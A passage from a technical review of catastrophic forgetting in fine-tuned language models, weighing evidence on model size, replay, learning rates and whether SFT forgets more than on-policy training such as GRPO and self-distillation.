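Because replay multiplies N, its effect can be expressed as extra parameters. According to the formula, a model trained on court opinions with 1% replay forgets as little as a model 3.6 times larger trained without replay. The factor is 6.4 for scientific papers and 92 for mathematics problems. Bethune and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the new text differs from the pretraining data, with replay helping most where the two are least alike. For modest differences in size, these factors fit Marek and colleagues'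 finding that replay matters more than size. But a hundredfold increase in parameters would reduce forgetting more than 1% replay would in all twelve kinds of text, if the formula held for so large an increase.

Forgetting rises with the amount of new text, D, because Bethune and colleagues stopped each run when the model began to overfit, which happens later with more text. The constant E is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text and remains even when the "new" text is ordinary pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the improvement made late in pretraining. The formula's forecast for a frontier model consists almost entirely of this constant, so it mostly reflects a learning-rate schedule, and a developer with a different schedule might see a different value.

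Differences in learning rate may also explain part of the apparent benefit of size. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at one thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore took smaller steps, which generally cause less forgetting.

There is some evidence that the difference in learning rates mattered little. A formula fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared one learning rate, predicted the results of the two larger ones with an average error of 0.83%. But that error is a percentage of the total loss after fine-tuning, most of which has nothing to do with forgetting. On a loss of 3, for example, the error would be about 0.025, more than a fifth of the 0.11 rise the formula predicts when the largest model is fine-tuned on scientific papers without replay. An error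 of that size could hide an effect of the learning rate.

These experiments are still the best evidence that size itself reduces forgetting. They cover only one ratio of training tokens to parameters, because a full grid of sizes and training lengths would have cost too much. They therefore don't show whether size helps as much at around 2,000 tokens per parameter, as in many released small models.

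### Lost access and lost knowledge

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it has merely stopped using. They trained a 12.6-million-parameter model on an artificial language in which each sentence starts as one symbol and expands into two, then four, and eventually sixteen tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms.

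After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six expansions for each symbol and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the other three. They then tested whether the model still produced the deleted expansions, and whether it could still predict what came next in a sentence that already contained them.

The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from one half to almost zero, but it could still interpret them for orders of magnitude more training steps. Throughout that period, its internal representations of the deleted expansions stayed almost identical to those of the synonyms it still used. The representations diverged and the predictions got worse only much later.

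The learning rate, η, affects suppression and real loss of knowledge differently. Fine-tuning pushes the model steadily away from the deleted expansions, so after t steps the relevant parameters have moved about η·t, and the time to suppression is proportional to 1/η. Real loss is slower and comes from random differences between batches of text. Because these partly cancel, the parameters move only about η·√t, and the time to real loss is proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and real loss takes a hundred times as many.

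Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training so that it no longer pushed against tokens the model had already suppressed. The slow loss continued as before, as expected if random movement causes it. When they pulled the parameters strongly enough towards their pretrained values, the model kept its representations for the whole run but still stopped producing the deleted expansions.

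They found the same order of events in a model with 34 million parameters that had learned English and French. Fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, or about 3 million tokens, while its representations of French deteriorated only later. When the researchers retrained it on both languages before that deterioration, its French came back almost at once, but when they waited until well afterwards, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. They saw a similar separation only "in limited cases" when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single style of code formatting.

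Luo and colleagues did not test whether the separation depends on size. In their account, suppression depends on how much the new text changes the probability of each token, not on the number of parameters. Size could still matter through the learning rate. If a larger model trains at a third of the rate, suppression takes three times as many steps and real loss nine times as many, so the model would spend more of its fine-tuning with abilities that are suppressed but recoverable. Long pretraining might shorten this phase in small released models, since Springer and colleagues' experiments suggest that less random movement of the parameters is enough to damage such models. But a larger network has more parameters moving randomly, and it is unclear whether their movements average out or add up.

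If large models do stay recoverable for longer, researchers could detect this by comparing how much retraining models of different sizes need to recover, but not by comparing their accuracy.

### What small experiments cannot show

Theory does not yet let us extrapolate from these models to the largest ones. Many analyses of wide networks assume that fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the outputs change in proportion. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this kind of approximation on individual facts, using LoRA on released models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They made small changes to the parameters in a few directions, measured how the model's confidence in each fact responded, and used these measurements to predict its response to other small changes. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.974 or higher.

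Five predictions of actual forgetting based on the same method nevertheless failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact required a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest for which Su and Zhang had checked the method. They also derived a safe limit on the probability of forgetting. It held in every condition they tested, but applies only to facts whose response to a nudge stays fairly stable during training. Most of their runs lasted 40 steps. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with a proportional version of their network, which reproduced the timing of suppression for the simplest rules but was too slow for the more complex ones.

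The experiments also cover a narrow range of outcomes. Most measured the loss on ordinary text or the use of simple rules, and advanced abilities may be more or less robust than average prediction. Most also added only one new task, and Marek and colleagues warn that a long series of tasks could cause other problems, such as a declining ability to learn. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work.

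Researchers also cannot create every combination of model size and training length. Giving a model with 100 billion parameters the 17,000 tokens per parameter that filled the tiny English-Spanish model would take 1,700 trillion tokens, 47 times the 36 trillion in the table. Frontier models are therefore unlikely to be that crowded for now, but nobody can directly test how one would behave if it were. A small model with few tokens per parameter takes little compute to train. One with a billion parameters reaches 15 tokens per parameter after only 15 billion tokens, but it is then a poor model with few advanced abilities to lose. A small model can match a frontier model's ratio of tokens to parameters or come closer to its abilities, but it cannot do both.

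## Fine-tuning at several model sizes

Researchers can fine-tune released models that are much larger than any they could afford to pretrain. They usually take several sizes from one family, fine-tune them all on the same data in the same way, and compare what each has forgotten. The results conflict. Forgetting grew with size in one experiment, shrank in two, and stayed the same in another. In the experiment with the largest models, it followed no consistent pattern. In an older experiment, training harmed small models and helped large ones.

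Much of this conflict comes from differences in how the researchers measured the loss and how hard they trained the models. When we allow for both, the results are compatible with the idea that size helps among the smallest models and that its benefit becomes hard to detect above three or four billion parameters.

### What the experiments found

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* that larger models forget more. (This is not the Luo group that separated suppressed knowledge from lost knowledge.) The study used four sizes of BLOOMZ, from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. BLOOMZ is an open multilingual model family already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model learned five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions about a passage, explaining how two sentences relate,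 and writing headlines. The forgetting score is the drop in accuracy on older abilities as a percentage of the starting accuracy, averaged over the five stages.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, this score rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% to 18.4%. On a set of reasoning tests, it rose from 6.7% to 13.6%. Two sizes of mT0, a family with a different architecture, showed the same pattern on MMLU, with 9.2% at 1.2 billion parameters and 20.2% at 3.7 billion. Luo and colleagues suggested that the stronger models lost more because they started with higher scores, since all sizes ended with similar ones. BLOOMZ goes up to 176 billion parameters, but the team lacked the computing power to test beyond 7.1 billion. They thought a model with 70 billion or more might need smaller parameter changes to learn the same tasks.

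*RL's Razor* mainly compares SFT with reinforcement learning, but an appendix repeats its SFT experiment on chemistry questions with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on six older benchmarks and drew a curve through the runs with the best combinations of the two. Larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size. The appendix also miscites Luo and colleagues as evidence that forgetting diminishes with size.

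*CapTrack* covers the widest range of recent models. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material. The SFT data for each field contained 60,000 examples, half of them from that field. They measured changes on 28 benchmarks as percentages of each model's scores before fine-tuning. They grouped the models into small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 and 80 billion) and found no consistent trend across the groups. The clearest exception was that smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly.

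Two studies found that larger models forget less. Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks. They trained each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, then measured what share of its previously correct answers stayed correct. That share rose with model size, both with ordinary fine-tuning and with two methods designed to limit forgetting. Every model in the main comparison learned all its new questions, so differences in how much the models learned can't explain the result.

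*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* fine-tuned models on some language pairs and tested them on others. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot substantially less than the 0.5-billion version on every pair. In M2M-124, a family built for translation, the 0.6-billion model forgot on fewer pairs than the 0.2-billion one. The paper tested only two sizes per family, so its results cannot show at what size between them forgetting starts to decrease, or whether it keeps decreasing in larger models.

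Bai and colleagues found that the effect changed sign with model size. Training from human feedback lowered the average test score of small models and raised that of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They trained seven sizes, starting at 13 million parameters, so each model was on average about four times the size of the next smaller one. The paper gives the second-largest model 13 billion parameters in one passage and 12 billion in another. Either figure is close to the largest size used in most research on forgetting.

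### Points lost and shares lost

The increase in forgetting with model size that Luo and colleagues found depends on their measure. Guessing on MMLU yields 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ model started at 27.2%, so it could lose only about 8% of its score before reaching chance, while the largest started at 33.1% and could lose about 24%. All four models ended close to 25%, which Luo and colleagues point out is nearly random, so on this test their forgetting score mostly reflects how far above chance each model started.

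The reading test allows a fuller comparison. It also has four options per question, so random guessing would average 25%. Subtracting 25 points from each score shows how much of its above-chance performance each model lost over the whole sequence.

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU, before and after | Reading, before and after | Reported forgetting in reading | Above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
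| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

With this correction, the largest model lost the smallest share. The six reasoning tests offer two to five options per question, so guessing would average about 37%. As shares of the score above that level, the losses are 50%, 29%, 47% and 44% in order of model size, with no trend. The larger models did lose more points, which might matter to a user, but the results do not show that their knowledge was more fragile.

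*CapTrack* measures losses as a percentage of the starting score, which can make larger models look more stable because they usually start with higher scores. For example, a loss of 5 points is 12.5% of a score of 40 but only 6.25% of a score of 80. The paper lists this among its limitations. Measuring losses in points would tend to make those of larger models look worse than they do in percentages.

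The choice between points and percentages matters less for *RL's Razor*. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports average general-ability scores for untouched models of the same Qwen 2.5 family: 58.4 at 3 billion parameters, 66.2 at 7 billion and 68.3 at 14 billion. If each model lost 10 points, the relative loss would be 17% for the smallest and 15% for the largest. A trade-off that stayed the same across model sizes in points would also stay almost the same in percentages.

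Cho and colleagues correct for a different kind of headroom. Larger models forgot less under ordinary fine-tuning, which left less forgetting for a protective method to prevent. They therefore calculated the share of it that their own method prevented:

share recovered = 100 × (R_method − R_plain) / (100 − R_plain)

R is the percentage of previously correct answers that remain correct. If ordinary fine-tuning keeps 60% and the method keeps 80%, the method recovers half of the loss. If ordinary fine-tuning keeps 80%, the method needs only 90% to recover half. With four or eight old examples available, the method recovered an average of 46.6% of the loss for the smallest model, 50.6% for the middle one and 69.4% for the largest. This share grew with model size even though larger models forgot less under ordinary fine-tuning.

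This correction doesn't remove lucky guesses. The smallest model answered 418 of 1,096 CommonsenseQA questions correctly, or 38%. If it guessed evenly among the five options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 170 of those 418 answers were lucky guesses. If training only reshuffled the guesses, the model would keep about 68% of its correct answers without having lost any knowledge. A model that started at 80% accuracy would keep about 95%. Some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from larger models having fewer lucky answers to lose.

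Each model also had its own training and test sets. The smallest model had 678 CommonsenseQA questions left to learn, and a stronger model would have fewer. Since all three models made 25 passes through their new questions, a weaker model took more training steps. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ. Testing all three models on the same questions would help, but the models would then differ in how much they already knew.

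### Whether the training was really the same

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned every model at a learning rate of 0.00002. *CapTrack* used a twentieth of that rate for SFT, as did Cho and colleagues in their main experiments with Qwen3. Such differences can affect whether a model keeps any measurable old ability. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues raised their rate tenfold, to 0.00001, and trained their smallest model for ten passes. With ordinary fine-tuning, it kept 21.8% of its correct CommonsenseQA answers, about what guessing would give. Luo and colleagues used twice that learning rate, which may help explain why their models ended so close to chance.

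Using one learning rate for all model sizes doesn't make the comparison fair. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower rates, and Bethune and colleagues lowered their fine-tuning rates to match. At a shared rate, a large model takes steps that are unusually large for its size, which could exaggerate its forgetting. But Luo and colleagues also trained their smallest models on half as many processors, with half as many examples per step and so twice as many steps. That difference would probably increase forgetting in the small models, so the two problems may partly cancel out.

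In *CapTrack*, the shared learning rate may have been too low for the large models to learn much law. After SFT, scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by 9.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but did not change for Llama 3.3 70B and fell by 0.7% for the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The large models may already have been good at these tasks, so this is weak evidence about the learning rate. But the published comparison by size uses the legal experiments, so it compares forgetting in models that gained very different amounts from the training.

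The medical results are hard to use as an alternative. On a test of how strongly a text gives health advice, SFT raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 140% and lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B by 34%. On a test of causal claims in medical research, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model improved by 350%, so its original score was at most about 22%. Gains this large reflect weak starting scores more than how much medicine the models learned.

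*CapTrack* reports a LoRA experiment with Llama 3.1 8B in which raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001 consistently improved performance on legal tasks but worsened retention, at all three LoRA ranks. A comparison of model sizes at a single learning rate may therefore measure each model at a different point in this trade-off.

*RL's Razor* handles this better by comparing whole curves. Its main SFT experiments varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00009, along with the number of examples per step, the schedule and the number of passes through the data. However, a curve covers only the settings tried. Joshi and colleagues used chemistry questions from the same source and largely avoided forgetting with gentler settings, even in a 14-billion-parameter model. The identical trade-offs in *RL's Razor* may therefore show that its training settings were too aggressive at all three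 sizes. If so, they don't establish that learning chemistry requires the same amount of forgetting in each model.

With LoRA, the share of parameters trained can vary across model sizes even if the rank is constant. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, this share was 0.46% at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.22% at 7 billion and 0.28% at 14 billion. Keeping the share constant requires a different rank for each size. It is unclear whether using the same rank or the same share would count as the same training.

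Bai and colleagues had the most serious problem of this kind. In their method, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate preference model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Almost all the comparisons used answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models had seen little text like that of small models. Bai and colleagues thought this might have made small models harder to train. Small models were also less stable, so the team stopped some runs early.

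The small models may therefore have lost ability because the training suited them badly, not because they were small. Testing this would require feedback on answers from models of each size. Bai and colleagues expected larger models' known resistance to forgetting to explain part of their result, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of where the feedback came from.

### Family and training history

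Most of these experiments compare sizes within one family, which removes some differences in architecture and data. *CapTrack* instead averages across families, which are unevenly distributed among its size groups. The small group contains one Qwen and one Gemma model, the medium group contains one model from each of the three families, and the large group contains one Llama and one Qwen model. Families differed greatly in how much they forgot. After SFT on legal material, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% in Gemma models and 4.3% in Llama models but stayed stable in Qwen models. The length and detail of answers fell by 39.3% in Gemma models, 35.8% in Llama models and 3.4% in Qwen models.

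Large models could look more stable than they are because their group doesn't include Gemma, and leaving Llama out of the small group could have the same effect there. *CapTrack* also publishes results for each model, but it covers at most three sizes from any one family. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, which reduces test noise but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the model again.

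The largest model in *CapTrack*, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, may not be the largest in the sense relevant to forgetting. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4-billion dense models in the small group. If forgetting depends on active parameters, the study has only one large model, Llama 3.3 70B. If it depends on total parameters, the study has two, from different families and with different architectures. Either way, it has too few large models to establish a trend at the largest sizes.

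A model's earlier fine-tuning can affect forgetting as much as its size does. Luo and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-7B, the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. After training on the five writing tasks, LLaMA had lost 84% of its above-chance reading score and Alpaca only 35%. That gap is much wider than the one between the BLOOMZ models with 1.1 and 7.1 billion parameters. But earlier fine-tuning doesn't always reduce forgetting. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ lost 66%, compared with 51% for BLOOM, the model it was fine-tuned from.

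The two LLaMA models had nearly the same starting scores, so headroom explains little of their difference. BLOOMZ started higher than BLOOM in reading, at 48.8% against 38.3%. Its developers had fine-tuned it on a collection of instruction tasks, and the ability it gained from them may have been less robust than what BLOOM acquired in pretraining. Whatever the reason, someone comparing a small and a large model with different fine-tuning histories could easily mistake an effect of history for an effect of size.

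This is a particular problem for predictions about frontier models, because their developers train them much more extensively after pretraining. *CapTrack* tested only models that had already had some of this training, so it is closer to practice in this respect. But the training differs between model families and is mostly undisclosed, so the researchers couldn't control for it.

### Crowded small models

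*RL's Razor* and Cho and colleagues both used Qwen models, so differences between model families cannot explain why they disagree. But they used different generations of Qwen, and their size ranges barely overlap, since Cho and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters and *RL's Razor* started at 3 billion.

The difference may come from how much spare capacity the models had after pretraining. If the three Qwen3 models were pretrained on equal amounts of text, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had nearly seven times as many tokens per parameter as the 4-billion one. On the same assumption, the ratio between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the translation study would be 14. If spare capacity matters as Marek and colleagues argue, the smallest models would forget most. Both studies that found less forgetting in larger models included models with less than a billion parameters.

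The studies whose smallest models were larger also fit this explanation if crowding matters less above 3 billion parameters. *RL's Razor* found no change from 3 to 14 billion, and *CapTrack* found no consistent trend from 4 to 80 billion. After the correction for guessing, the BLOOMZ results no longer conflict with this explanation. None of these studies measured spare capacity, so the explanation is still inferred from the size of the smallest models in each study.

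The forgetting formula of Bethune and colleagues gives another reason why a benefit of size might become hard to see. In the earlier example of scientific papers without replay, it gives a rise in loss of 0.11 for their largest model, which has 1.27 billion parameters. Extrapolated beyond the model sizes they tested, it gives about 0.09 at 3 billion parameters and 0.07 at 14 billion. The larger model would still forget less, but a difference of 0.02 in loss would be hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks, especially when the learning rate can change accuracy by several points.

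If this pattern is real, experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters should predict the behaviour of much larger models better than experiments on models below a billion. But the evidence for a levelling off is limited. In the Pythia experiments in *A Deafening Silence*, models still forgot far less at 12 billion parameters than at 160 million, and a few unchanged curves and averages cannot rule out a moderate further benefit from size. The sign change that Bai and colleagues reported also happened well above 3 billion parameters, though it is only weak evidence against a levelling off because of its confounds.

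### What the tests cover

Whether size appears to matter also depends on which abilities researchers test. After training on legal material, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *CapTrack* scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. Researchers who ran only the first two tests would have found no forgetting. Multilingual ability was among the most vulnerable abilities in the study, and its losses showed no consistent relation to model size.

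*CapTrack* reports that fine-tuning damaged mainly the small and medium models in several abilities besides citations: mathematics, keeping answers to a required format, covering the relevant information and attempting tasks with incomplete instructions. Its discussion of individual abilities mentions none where the large models did systematically worse. This suggests that large models may be more stable, although the uneven mix of model families could also explain the pattern. An average over all abilities could easily hide a benefit of size that is limited to a few.

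Cho and colleagues measured their size effect on questions from the same benchmark as the new questions, where forgetting was substantial. They also tested models on unrelated benchmarks. After training on MMLU questions, their own method raised the average on those benchmarks by 0.88 points, and ordinary fine-tuning did about equally well. A model can therefore forget many earlier answers on one benchmark while its average on others slightly improves, so a size effect measured on the training benchmark may not carry over to unrelated ones.

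The format of the questions can even determine whether the measured effect is positive. After feedback training, Bai and colleagues' 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when the prompt had no worked examples, but about the same as before when it included them. The training may therefore have taught them to understand what a bare question was asking for, without adding much knowledge. They also did not improve on TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory. A study that used only TriviaQA, or that always supplied worked examples, would have missed the benefit for large models.

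The small models' losses could likewise reflect a change in how they responded rather than lost knowledge. If so, the change of sign would be weak evidence about what models of different sizes retain.

The table gives each study's result and the factor most likely to distort its comparison across sizes.

| Study | Parameters | Forgetting in larger models | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | Harm in small models, benefit at 13 billion and above | Feedback mostly on answers from 52-billion models |
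| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | More | Scores close to chance after training |
| *RL's Razor* | 3 to 14 billion | The same | Training settings possibly too aggressive at every size |
| *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* | 0.2 to 0.6 billion; 0.5 to 7 billion | Less | Only two sizes per family |
| *CapTrack* | 4 to 80 billion | No consistent pattern | Uneven mix of families and unequal learning |
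| Cho and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Less | Different training and test questions for each size |

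## Whether the ranking of training methods holds

A team choosing a training method for a large model needs only the ranking of methods on small models to hold. Researchers currently dispute one such ranking. Several groups have reported that SFT causes more forgetting than on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. But in November 2026, Joshi and colleagues showed that much of the difference disappears when SFT uses gentler settings.

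### The case for on-policy training

Reinforcement learning is the best-known on-policy method. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the results below, scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. SFT, by contrast, trains on example answers that may be very unlike anything the model would have written.

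*RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with SFT on Qwen 2.5 3B, using mathematics, chemistry and tool use (choosing the right software call for a request) as new tasks. In the best reinforcement learning runs, old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved. With SFT, improving the new skill came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

The researchers explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

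KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · ln( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned model, x is a prompt from the new task, and the sum covers every possible answer y. Suppose the original model divides its probability evenly between two correct ways of answering. The KL divergence is 0.02 if fine-tuning changes the split to 60/40 and 1.61 if it changes the split to 99/1. Both fine-tuned models are equally accurate, but the second has moved much further from the original.

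To test this account with little compute, the researchers trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings, compared with 71% in the language models. When the researchers used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original network's own predictions, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. On this account, forgetting depends more on which answers the model is trained on than on the training algorithm.

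A proof in the paper suggests why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. If we discard a model's wrong answers and keep the right ones in the same proportions, we get the distribution nearest to the model's own that contains only right answers. Each training step moves the model towards that distribution. Under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet, the process ends at the always-correct model nearest to the original.

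Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same ranking in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In their most extreme case, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions. SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the average. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also caused little forgetting. They concluded that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting mainly because it used on-policy data. SFT also caused far less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of training answers before each pass through the data.

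### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many organisations only have examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to learn on-policy from such examples. One model acts as both student and teacher:

1. The student sees a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the same question together with an expert's answer. It assigns probabilities to each possible next token at every point in the student's answer.
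3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, and the cycle repeats.

The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of tool-use questions unaided and all of them when it could see an expert's answer. As a teacher, it also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT-trained model did, with KL divergences of 0.68 and 1.26 respectively.

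Shenfeld and colleagues expected self-distillation to improve with model size because larger models learn better from examples in a prompt. When the new task was chemistry, self-distillation scored lower on it than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. A team that tested only the smallest model would have chosen the wrong method for the other two.

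### Retuning SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each competing method by its score on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues reran the tool-use experiment with the two SFT configurations described earlier. The aggressive one used a learning rate of 0.00005 and 64 examples per step, and the gentler one used 0.00001 and 16. The gentler one scored 1.03 points lower on the new task. Compared with the untouched model, the aggressive version lost 10.7 points of earlier ability, the gentler one lost 1.4, and self-distillation lost 0.6. Anyone who selected settings by tool-use score would have chosen the aggressive version and concluded that SFT causes catastrophic forgetting.

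They also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. In the table, the first number in each cell is the change on the new task and the second is the average change on other tasks, both in points. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
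| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO in the case where SFT had looked worst. GRPO still retained more in the 1-billion-parameter model, by 2.6 and 3.6 points, but not in the 8-billion one. If that pattern continued, reinforcement learning would retain little more than SFT in very large models, though two sizes can't establish a trend. The comparison also favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues searched for better SFT settings but tried only one GRPO setup per case.

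Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the original model's answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the number of examples per step, from 128 to 16 in three of the four cases, which gives eight times as many steps per pass. Marek and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models with 6 million parameters. Lower learning rates in fine-tuning reduced forgetting at the same final loss on the new language, but training took more steps and the benefit diminished as the rate fell.

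Even the original learning rate is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' paper gives 0.000005 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but Joshi and colleagues followed the released training script and used 0.00005 for SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing settings for retention as well as gain

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by a joint score, which adds the change in accuracy on the new task to the change in average accuracy on nine earlier abilities. A model that gains 30 points and loses 4 scores 26. They applied this rule to SFT and self-distillation at two model sizes, with chemistry, tool use and questions from the US bar exam as new tasks. These joint scores follow from their published accuracies:

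| New task | SFT, 7B | Self-distillation, 7B | SFT, 14B | Self-distillation, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33.2 | 33.8 | 25.2 | 26.7 |
| Tool use | 25.8 | 26.4 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Bar exam | 13.4 | 21.3 | 14.5 | 21.7 |

Self-distillation's large advantage on the bar exam was almost unchanged in the larger model. In tool use, its lead of less than a point became a deficit of one point, but both differences are small enough to be noise. A ranking with a wide margin after careful tuning is therefore more likely to transfer than one with a narrow margin, at least when the model only doubles in size.

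The best SFT settings also carried over to the larger model. They were identical at both sizes for chemistry and tool use, and for the bar exam the learning rate changed only from 0.00005 to 0.00004. The best settings for self-distillation changed more. The larger model still needed tuning, because it could also forget catastrophically.

The joint score can hide large losses, because a nine-point loss in one ability lowers the average by only one point. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT for the bar exam lost 19 points in mathematics and 23 in following instructions. Joshi and colleagues therefore also try a second rule, which selects the largest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting. With a limit of 3 points at 7 billion parameters, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3. With a limit of 2 points, the gains were 8.6 and 7.3. In chemistry, SFT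 led by 3.4 points under the 2-point limit. The ranking depends on the task and on how much forgetting the user will accept.

Joshi and colleagues describe a way to tune for retention without a full search. It starts with the smallest number of examples per step and a middle learning rate. If the model loses more than 2 points of earlier ability, the next run uses a lower rate; otherwise it uses a higher one. A final run then tests whether more examples per step would help. For SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model, this took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best joint score on the third. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and responses to harmful prompts led to the same choices as testing all nine abilities.

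### What remains of the on-policy advantage

Self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT before forgetting became severe. This could matter more for large models, where a team may be unable to do even four trial runs and has to guess the rate. But Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT, and Joshi and colleagues estimate 1.9 times for training alone.

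Self-distillation also helped when the examples contained only final answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. Joshi and colleagues did not test this case.

Joshi and colleagues' criticism also applies less clearly to *RL's Razor*, which did not select settings by new-task score. The settings they chose for SFT in chemistry fall within the range that *RL's Razor* searched, so overly aggressive settings are a less likely explanation for its results than they first appear. Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting that *RL's Razor* reported, even when they selected by new-task score alone. They don't know why, but an unidentified difference in training or testing may explain the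 discrepancy.

Independent evidence also supports the claim that reinforcement learning can cause little forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with versions that had further reinforcement learning, and found that those versions were only negligibly worse at following instructions.

### When on-policy training forgets

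In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. (This is a third group led by a researcher named Luo.) They suspected that earlier studies had understated forgetting by using tasks that might already have been in the pretraining data. In a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy with GRPO fell from 59.3% right after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting, but still less than SFT, which is the usual ranking.

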